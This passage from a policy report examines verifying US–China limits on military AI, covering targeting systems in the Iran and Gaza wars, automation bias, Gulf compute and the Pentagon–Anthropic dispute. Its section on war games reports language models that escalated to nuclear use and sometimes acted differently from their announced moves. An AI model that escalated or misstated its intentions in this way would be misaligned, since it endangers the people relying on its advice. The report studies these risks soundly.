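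Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Breaking Defense also reported that the Pentagon can waive the directive's two senior reviews when the military need is urgent. Such a need is most likely to arise during a war.

China published its own definition in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable kind five features:

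- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, then adding an off switch would make any such weapon acceptable. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five anyway, because a weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal and one that no one can stop would endanger its owner.

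| Case | Pentagon directive | China's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a crewed ship | Allowed, usually without the extra reviews | Acceptable, because the crew can switch it off |
| Swarm that picks its own targets | Allowed after two reviews, which officials can waive | Acceptable unless it has all five features |
| AI target list that an officer approves | Counts as a human selecting targets | Acceptable |
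| Cyberattack by an agent | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| AI advice to a nuclear commander | Not covered | Not covered |

The American column omits the cyberattack because the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The two governments could therefore sign a joint statement against "unacceptable" autonomous weapons without cancelling any programmes. The American policy goes further than the Chinese definition because it sets up a procedure that projects must go through. China may have similar internal rules, but it has not published any.

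The American rules are also changing. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. Its other decisions suggest that it wants more freedom in how it uses AI. Early in the year it began requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took coercive measures against Anthropic for refusing to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and has set the first deadlines for that work, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up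 Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new directive to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover the software that drafts target lists, which the present rules mostly miss because it doesn't fire weapons itself. Recent wars suggest that this software matters at least as much as the weapons.

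### The war with Iran

In the 2026 war American commanders used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to it in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages into one picture, ranks possible targets, and suggests which unit should strike and with what. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

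Normally in American military planning, according to Defense One (2026), a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners write the war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Maven shortens some of these stages. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI could do in seconds work that took hours or days, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

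Human control of military AI depends on staff as well as on rules. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, though each target could have been considered for longer, because many officers work at once and they had probably prepared much of the list before the war. If a proper last check takes one person an hour, checking 1,000 targets in a day needs 42 people on duty around the clock.

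On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a military base. Most of the victims were children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike have changed. In March, former officials and others blamed poor human record-keeping, not AI, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In July, three sources told CNN that commanders had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that Maven had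 recommended the site and that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying it as a school, according to EconoTimes and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. According to a partisan newsletter post, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg also reported in the same investigation that officials involved in an internal review listed old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes.

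The Pentagon has not released that review, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. The causes are compatible, though. The data were wrong, the software passed them on, and people in a hurry did not check. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, in which case the strike on Minab complied with every version of Bessent's rule.

Some analysts conclude instead that better use of AI would have helped. Software could compare each target with public maps and flag a school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Cooper's command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI to verify intelligence. Lawfare blames the Pentagon, not AI, and notes that a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, for which the department hired about 166 people, had included using AI for this purpose. A rule about human involvement would not restore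 those staff.

Claims that AI makes strikes more precise also need evidence. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars studied early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose over the period, though the rise may have had other causes. Military Times reported that, in 2024 data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The system has probably improved since then.

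### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza provided the first detailed accounts of officers quickly approving targets generated by AI. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They described the Lavender system, which scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had accepted the system after checking a sample and finding it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

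One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. The officers spoke anonymously. The two sides disagree more about what officers did under pressure than about what the rules required. Outsiders would need the logs to check what officers did, and they have not seen them.

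### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Volunteers saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. After their first answer, a robot gave an opinion, which they did not know was random. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

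These volunteers were not soldiers, and the task was hard enough to give them reason to doubt themselves. An analyst with time and other evidence might resist better, but wartime targeting is often closer to the experiment than to a calm review.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short course on AI could therefore make officers more likely to over-rely on it than no course at all.

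A human check quickly loses value when the reviewer is biased towards accepting the software's judgement. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer who spots 80 per cent of the errors lets 20 through. If the same reviewer, working under the same rule, defers to the software on 60 per cent of the errors they spot, they reject only 32 and let 68 through.

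None of this proves that people should leave the decision to machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of American Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a day in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all identified the same enemy position. Ramos gave the order to fire, and the platoon wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged a contradiction, but still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where telling a child at play from one planting a bomb takes judgement. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open sea or high in the air. Ramos also told the commander immediately who was responsible, which no weapon can do.

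Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September agreed that people are needed in AI targeting but doubted that human approval alone keeps them in control when AI leaves so little time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Language models in war games

AI advice raises a further problem if the system tends to favour force. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes 21 games in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, announced a move and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games.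 All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Payne ran only 21 games, designed them as severe nuclear crises, and had no human players face the same situations. Developers have since replaced all three models. The deadline result may be the most useful, because a model that behaves well in tests without time pressure could behave differently in a real crisis.

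In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed more with the details of the scenario. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. Each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

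Another limitation of the games is that the models played leaders rather than advising them, and a leader can ignore advice. Still, together with the research on automation bias, the games are a good reason to worry about the last of the five cases, which existing promises do not cover.

### Why compliance is so hard to see

The same drone can be piloted remotely or operate autonomously. The difference may be a software setting, which an update can change across a whole fleet in minutes. An inspector who found the autonomous mode switched off could not be sure it was still off the next day. Even a guarantee that the software had not changed would not show how officers use it.

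Reading a weapon's code would help a little in checking whether it complies with limits, but the trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe here, because the code would also show a rival how the weapon recognises targets and so how to fool it.

Watching a weapon in action does not reliably show whether a person made the decision to attack, either. If a drone keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link, no one is steering it, but it might be flying to coordinates that a person chose. If a battery responds in half a second, no person approved that shot, but someone may have approved the conditions for it an hour earlier. When a bomb hits a target from a target list, an observer cannot tell whether an officer considered the strike for an hour or approved it in 20 seconds.

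Each side also has a growing reason to cheat, because jamming makes drones that need a human operator useless. An army that keeps its promise to keep humans in control may therefore lose the battles in which that promise matters most.

### What could still be checked

Rival governments can compare published rules. The Arms Control Association reports that in June the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would put the phrase about human judgement into law and say what it requires. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or stop them, a manual fallback and records of how they selected targets. A repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. China could publish similar rules without revealing how any weapon works. The US bill would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would test them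 faces a budget cut of two-thirds.

Outsiders can also partly observe how an army trains, through its exercises, manuals and staffing. If a command plans to strike 1,000 targets a day and has five people to review them, it cannot keep a promise of careful human judgement, even if its doctrine requires it. Foreign intelligence agencies could often estimate such numbers, and the United States and China could invite each other to watch a drill with invented targets.

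Logs offer the best evidence about real attacks, but only afterwards. A useful log would record what the software recommended, what warnings it showed, who approved the strike and how long they took. An army could hand over a hash of each day's log, as in Cankaya's system for data centres, so that a later inquiry could tell whether anyone had altered the log. The hash could not show that the log was honest to begin with, or force a government to release it. The US government has kept its Minab review secret from its own public and is unlikely to give China more.

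Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is the most promising subject, because the rule is simple and both leaders have endorsed it. The Senate draft would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The Pentagon went further than the Lima statement in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. China could be asked to make the same promise.

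Neither side would let the other inspect its launch systems. But if they went through the steps of a launch decision together, as Sun proposes, they could agree never to launch on a software warning without confirmation from a separate kind of sensor. A government could secretly break this promise, but keeping it mainly benefits the country that makes it, since its own computers might raise a false alarm.

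### Does an uncheckable rule restrain or mislead?

Defenders of a general promise can point to the ban on blinding lasers, which has held without inspections. A promise also gives officers, lawyers and legislators something to cite when a colleague wants to remove human control. The American directive has had some of this effect inside the Pentagon for 14 years without foreign inspectors.

Armies could easily do without such lasers, though, whereas both the United States and China are investing heavily in autonomy. A rule works inside an institution only if it is specific enough for someone to notice a breach. A Pentagon lawyer can ask whether a project passed its two reviews, but could do little with a promise that a human will be "involved".

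Critics usually warn that promises to keep a person involved create false comfort. If neither side fully keeps them, such promises could also make an accident look deliberate in a crisis, which is the misunderstanding the talks are supposed to prevent. Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American ship because of a software fault. If Washington believes that Beijing always has a person involved, it will conclude that a person ordered the attack.

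There is a good case for an unverified promise on nuclear launch, because each side wants to keep it anyway and a breach would most endanger the side that committed it. For conventional war, Bessent's version restrains very little and risks false attribution. It would be better if the two governments listed the actions that need a named officer's approval, set a minimum time for reviewing targets chosen in advance, and disclosed which defences fire automatically. An American captain who knew that a Chinese ship's guns were automatic would have one more reason to hold fire.

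## Whether computing power in the Gulf helps or hinders an agreement

Limits on data centres would be easier to check than limits on weapons, but they would fail if companies could move the work to a country outside the agreement, and the Gulf is an obvious place. The Gulf could also be a good place to test inspections, because its states depend on American chips and have not yet built most of their planned sites.

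### The Gulf's share of the world's compute

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the Gulf's share of AI compute. The rough estimates below count only the main announced projects and use assumed ranges for the world total.

| | Gulf AI capacity | World AI capacity (assumed) | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.3 GW, nearly ready | 30 to 60 GW | 0.5 to 1% |
| Early 2030s, if the Gulf states finish every project | About 7 GW | 150 to 300 GW | 2 to 5% |

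The 2026 figure covers the new buildings in Abu Dhabi and Ajman. Export licences suggest a similar amount. Hancock reports that Washington authorised 70,000 Nvidia chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, and these would draw about 220 MW. Older cloud data centres would raise the share a little.

Even 1 per cent of the world's compute is enough to break a strict limit. The finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could power about 64,000 chips. If these were only as fast as H100s, and their owner could link them efficiently, they would take less than five hours to reach the level that MIRI's draft treaty prohibits.

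American companies could use this gap much more easily than Chinese ones, since several of them can now install advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Beijing would therefore have good reason to reject a deal that covered only American and Chinese territory. The simplest remedy is to apply the limits to companies and chips wherever they are. Washington could then apply them to any Gulf site that uses American chips without asking a Gulf government to sign anything, and Beijing could do the same for sites that use Huawei chips.

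### Renting chips across a border

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can sign a contract with a foreign cloud provider, send its code and data over the internet, train a model on the provider's machines and download the result.

For years American law allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips remotely. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies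 that cannot buy the chips. There seems to be no public evidence that Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power in the Gulf.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The department issued its own rule before the bill became law. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

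The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips. They need a licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Officials decide each application case by case.
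- Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.
- Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their status under American export rules.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might divert them. No Gulf state is on that list, though Saudi Arabia and Qatar already needed licences. The rule formally repeals most of Biden's diffusion rule, so a later administration can no longer revive the old caps on the Gulf just by enforcing them.

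The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That many chips would reach the prohibited level in about two weeks, based on the figures in MIRI's draft. The rule will hold back companies that want to train at the frontier, but a strict treaty would need a much lower threshold.

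Networked data centres that operate as a single unit count as one data centre. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. It could run separate experiments that way but would struggle to train one large model, because linking the sites might bring them over the threshold. The rule also depends on suppliers knowing who their customers are, and a customer could hide its identity by using a shell company.

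The licences may matter more to an agreement than the ban does. Washington could let Chinese companies rent compute if they accept limits on how they use it. Unlike an exported chip, rented compute can be cut off as soon as the customer breaks the terms. Bessent is well placed to make such an offer, since the Treasury helped write the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But Beijing has blocked H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, and might be even less willing to rely on machines that Washington could switch off.

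### Inspection as the price of chips

The same dependence gives Washington leverage over the Gulf states, because a company there that breaks its promises can lose access to the next generation of chips. American officials could use this leverage to demand more than the reporting they required in 2025, such as a register of chips, visits by inspectors and network taps on external connections.

Abu Dhabi would be a sensible place to start installing taps, because they are cheaper to install while a data centre is under construction and G42 has yet to build 96 per cent of the planned campus. A trial there could also provide the false-alarm rates that both the United States and China would need.

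Washington gave up some of this leverage in July, when it let G42 import chips without a licence. It will regain that leverage on 6 April 2027, when G42 needs a new approval. But if US officials ask for too much, a Gulf government could turn to Huawei. The American companies that rent space on the campus might also object to monitoring that their competitors in the United States don't face.

A bigger weakness is that an American-run trial would prove little to China, which would see one more data centre under American supervision. The trial would do more for an agreement if Chinese engineers could examine the same model of tap, or if a third country published the results.

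### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first time a country has deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More attacks and threats followed.

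| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets |
| 1 April | A drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain |
| April | Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of its supposed location |
| 21 July | Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again |
| 15 September | AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones |

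Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain operation was effectively offline by September. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response.

Iran justified the July attack by claiming that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does hold military cloud contracts, but that does not show what the Bahrain site was used for. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in these sites as a "loyalty test" and then using them for military purposes.

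A site used only to verify an agreement would be a less tempting target, but it could still be hit by accident, as the damage in Bahrain shows. An accidental hit is more likely at Stargate UAE because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked, according to The Straits Times.

Cloud companies usually protect their customers by keeping copies of data in several places. That would be harder for a verification centre, because neither the United States nor China would want extra copies of its secrets. The centre would need a second site that could take over the checking, and a way to erase its data quickly if it were attacked.

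Emirati officials are considering putting some data centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They also plan air defences and jamming equipment. These are reasonable precautions against Iran, but they would make an agreement harder to verify. Satellite images would show less, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and a rival might suspect that the UAE was hiding something. The UAE could make verification easier by declaring each site and letting inspectors in before covering the building.

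Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran failed to end the Gulf's ambitions, and the continuing work in Abu Dhabi supports this. But Goldman reports that some insurers now refuse to cover certain risks. The danger may not stop companies from serving ordinary customers in the Gulf, but it is a good reason to keep a copy of anything critical elsewhere.

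### A data centre checked by both rivals

In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre as a way to check computations without exposing secrets. A third country or an international institution would control it, and both rivals would examine the building and the machines. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese training run. The Chinese operator sent out hashes of its data during the run, and now sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre. Machines there confirm that the data match the hashes and run American tests on the data. Both governments learn the result without China seeing the tests or the United States seeing the data, and the centre deletes everything.

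If the automatic tests cannot settle a dispute, a human assessor could look at the part of the data that the Chinese side agrees to show and report only whether that side complied. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any government or major AI company for some years afterwards.

They also describe a more ambitious version, in which the rivals would move some of their own AI training and services into neutral centres. A government that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there, so it would have a reason to stay. The two sides could move chips in equal steps as they gained confidence.

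The host could always seize the site by force, and it could also keep out staff or equipment and monitor the signals coming from the building. Harack and colleagues therefore want a host that is not strongly aligned with either side, and suggest building several centres in different countries so that no host could demand concessions by threatening to shut one down. They think construction could start at once, but concede that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

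### Would a Gulf state qualify?

The smaller version would need little of what the Gulf offers. A thousand chips would draw only about three megawatts, which many countries could supply. The Gulf's cheap energy and large investment funds would matter for the ambitious version, but that version would also put far more at risk in a war.

The Gulf states have one diplomatic advantage in that they want good relations with both China, which buys much of their oil, and the United States, which protects them. Because they would lose a lot by cheating either side, they might be as trustworthy a host as a country with no ties to either.

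However, the UAE is closer to the United States than to China. It hosts American troops, helped in the war against Iran, and promised to cut its AI ties with China. Its national security adviser also controls the AI company G42. China could reasonably fear that anything it sent to Abu Dhabi would reach Washington. American officials might worry that information they shared would reach China, given Alibaba's data centres in Dubai.

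Harack and colleagues do not name possible hosts. The comparison below is a rough judgement based on each country's position.

| Possible host | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Money, energy and new sites | American troops and chips, its own AI ambitions, Iranian attacks |
| Saudi Arabia | Uses both American and Chinese cloud suppliers | Relies on American protection, wants to be an AI power |
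| Qatar | Long experience as a mediator | Large American air base, stakes in Anthropic and xAI |
| Switzerland | Hosted the 2024 AI talks, belongs to no military alliance | Closer to the West than to China |
| Singapore | Works closely with both rivals | On Washington's new list of diversion risks, little spare land |
| Kazakhstan | Hosts a reserve of nuclear fuel for the IAEA | Close to Russia and China, little experience with AI data centres |

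Switzerland looks like the best choice for a small centre, perhaps with a second in Singapore or Kazakhstan to reassure Beijing. Kazakhstan's nuclear fuel reserve is a useful precedent because an international agency owns the sensitive material and Kazakhstan has agreed not to take it. The United States and China could also do without a host by using sealed rooms in their own data centres, as Cankaya proposes.

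### What to look for in 2027

The first evidence will come from the licences due by 17 February. If the Commerce Department lets some Chinese customers rent computing power on condition that they accept monitoring, it will have tested part of a possible US–China agreement. If it refuses them all, access to rented computing power will become another grievance between the two countries.

G42's approval in April will be a clearer test. If the terms were published and included a chip register and independent inspection, computing power in the Gulf would help an agreement, especially if officials from outside the United States could see the results. If Washington simply renewed G42's access because the company had become American-owned, it would waste its best chance to try out monitoring.

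Computing power in the Gulf would hinder an agreement if American companies started training frontier models there while Washington discussed limits that applied only inside the United States, or if investigators found Chinese companies using Gulf chips through intermediaries. No public evidence of either has emerged so far. The Gulf is therefore more useful for now as a place to test equipment than as neutral ground.

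## Whether governments and companies would keep a commitment

Even perfect monitoring, in the Gulf or elsewhere, would only show that someone had broken a promise. Before signing, each government has to judge whether the other would keep its word for years and could make its companies do the same. The closest precedent is a promise about hacking that Barack Obama and Xi made in 2015. Chinese hacking of American companies fell around that time but later rose again.

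### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In February 2013 a security company traced years of theft from businesses to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In September 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions shortly before Xi was due in Washington.

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up two working groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The promise left both countries free to spy on governments and armies, and it provided for no inspectors.

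The best figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. According to The Cipher Brief's account of FireEye's figures, active operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 in early 2015, about two dozen around the time of the agreement and a handful afterwards. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement.

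One critic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to establish a trend. The count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. But a year after the deal, the Council on Foreign Relations reported that a senior Justice Department official had confirmed that the attacks had become fewer and more focused.

FireEye gives several reasons for the fall. Xi was reorganising the army and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, security companies had exposed the hackers, and the US government had started to indict people and threaten sanctions. MIT Technology Review reports another theory, that commercial theft may never have been a priority for China's central government. If so, Xi gave up little by promising to stop it.

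Whether a theft broke the promise also depended on its purpose, which outsiders could rarely see. After the agreement, 13 of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Such software has military and commercial uses, so FireEye could not tell whether such a theft broke the promise without knowing who would use the files. A rule on how countries may use AI would raise the same problem.

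By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its commitment. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against companies, and linked them to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure why the hacking returned. One likely reason is that the ministry, whose hackers were more skilled, had taken over much of the work from the army. Another is that the United States had begun a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping the commitment.

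CNAS cites China's poor record on this deal as a reason for vigilance, though it still favours talks on military AI. The deal probably reduced theft for a few years, and the United States gave up almost nothing in return. But it seems to have worked only while Beijing had other reasons to comply.

Private companies did much of the checking. *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) suggests this as a possible basis for future agreements. AI companies could do similar checking, since they already detect attacks and attempts to copy their models. A government could then publish evidence of a breach without exposing its spies, although Beijing would be slow to believe an accusation from a Chinese company's American competitor.

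### American promises and the next president

China also has reasons to doubt that the United States would keep a commitment. In 2015 Obama agreed a nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal. Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The United States has also joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

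A treaty would bind the United States more firmly, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. New START passed in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, while a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 in 1999. Congress can instead approve an agreement by a simple majority in both chambers, as it did with SALT I. Neither method stops a later president from leaving, as the American withdrawals from the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987 showed.

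An agreement can also last without ratification. The US Senate never voted on SALT II, a 1979 limit on long-range missiles and bombers, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely observed it until 1986. Each could watch the other by satellite, and neither wanted to set off another arms buildup.

Spoken understandings between leaders have a worse record. The Geneva talks on AI did not continue after the change of US president in 2025. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, instead of agencies with expertise in and authority over frontier models. The State Department post that had helped lead the talks disappeared too. Neither government has renounced the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, though, so a principle can outlast the talks meant to develop it.

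The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker because there is no published text for Trump's successor to honour. After January 2029 a new president could drop it without telling anyone. It would be more likely to last if the Pentagon wrote it into its own rules, which officers follow until someone changes them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has stayed in force through three changes of president, although Trump has now ordered a rewrite.

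Xi faces no term limit, so he may still be in power when a promise he makes has to be kept. But no Chinese court or legislature could hold him to it. At a press conference in 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018, American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there.

### How far Washington can direct its laboratories

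A government can credibly promise only what it can make its companies do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the US government can put on one company, and at what point the courts might stop it.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

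The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

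The courts have disagreed about these measures. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

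The Pentagon's best argument is that a restricted model might stop working mid-operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, adds that a critical supplier cannot keep control over lawful military uses. Anthropic accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Lin pointed out that Hegseth had been ready to treat the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat.

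The most important finding for an agreement with China is that Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Beijing therefore could not treat an American company's safeguards as a guarantee of how the American armed forces would use AI, even if the company was sincere.

Washington used its power in this case to remove limits, but it could use similar pressure to impose them. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department has already used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. However, Asia Society also finds that no American agency has a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

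### How far Beijing can direct its laboratories

Beijing can intervene more directly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted an enormous share sale by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. If Xi decided that China's leading AI developers should stop a training run, they would probably stop.

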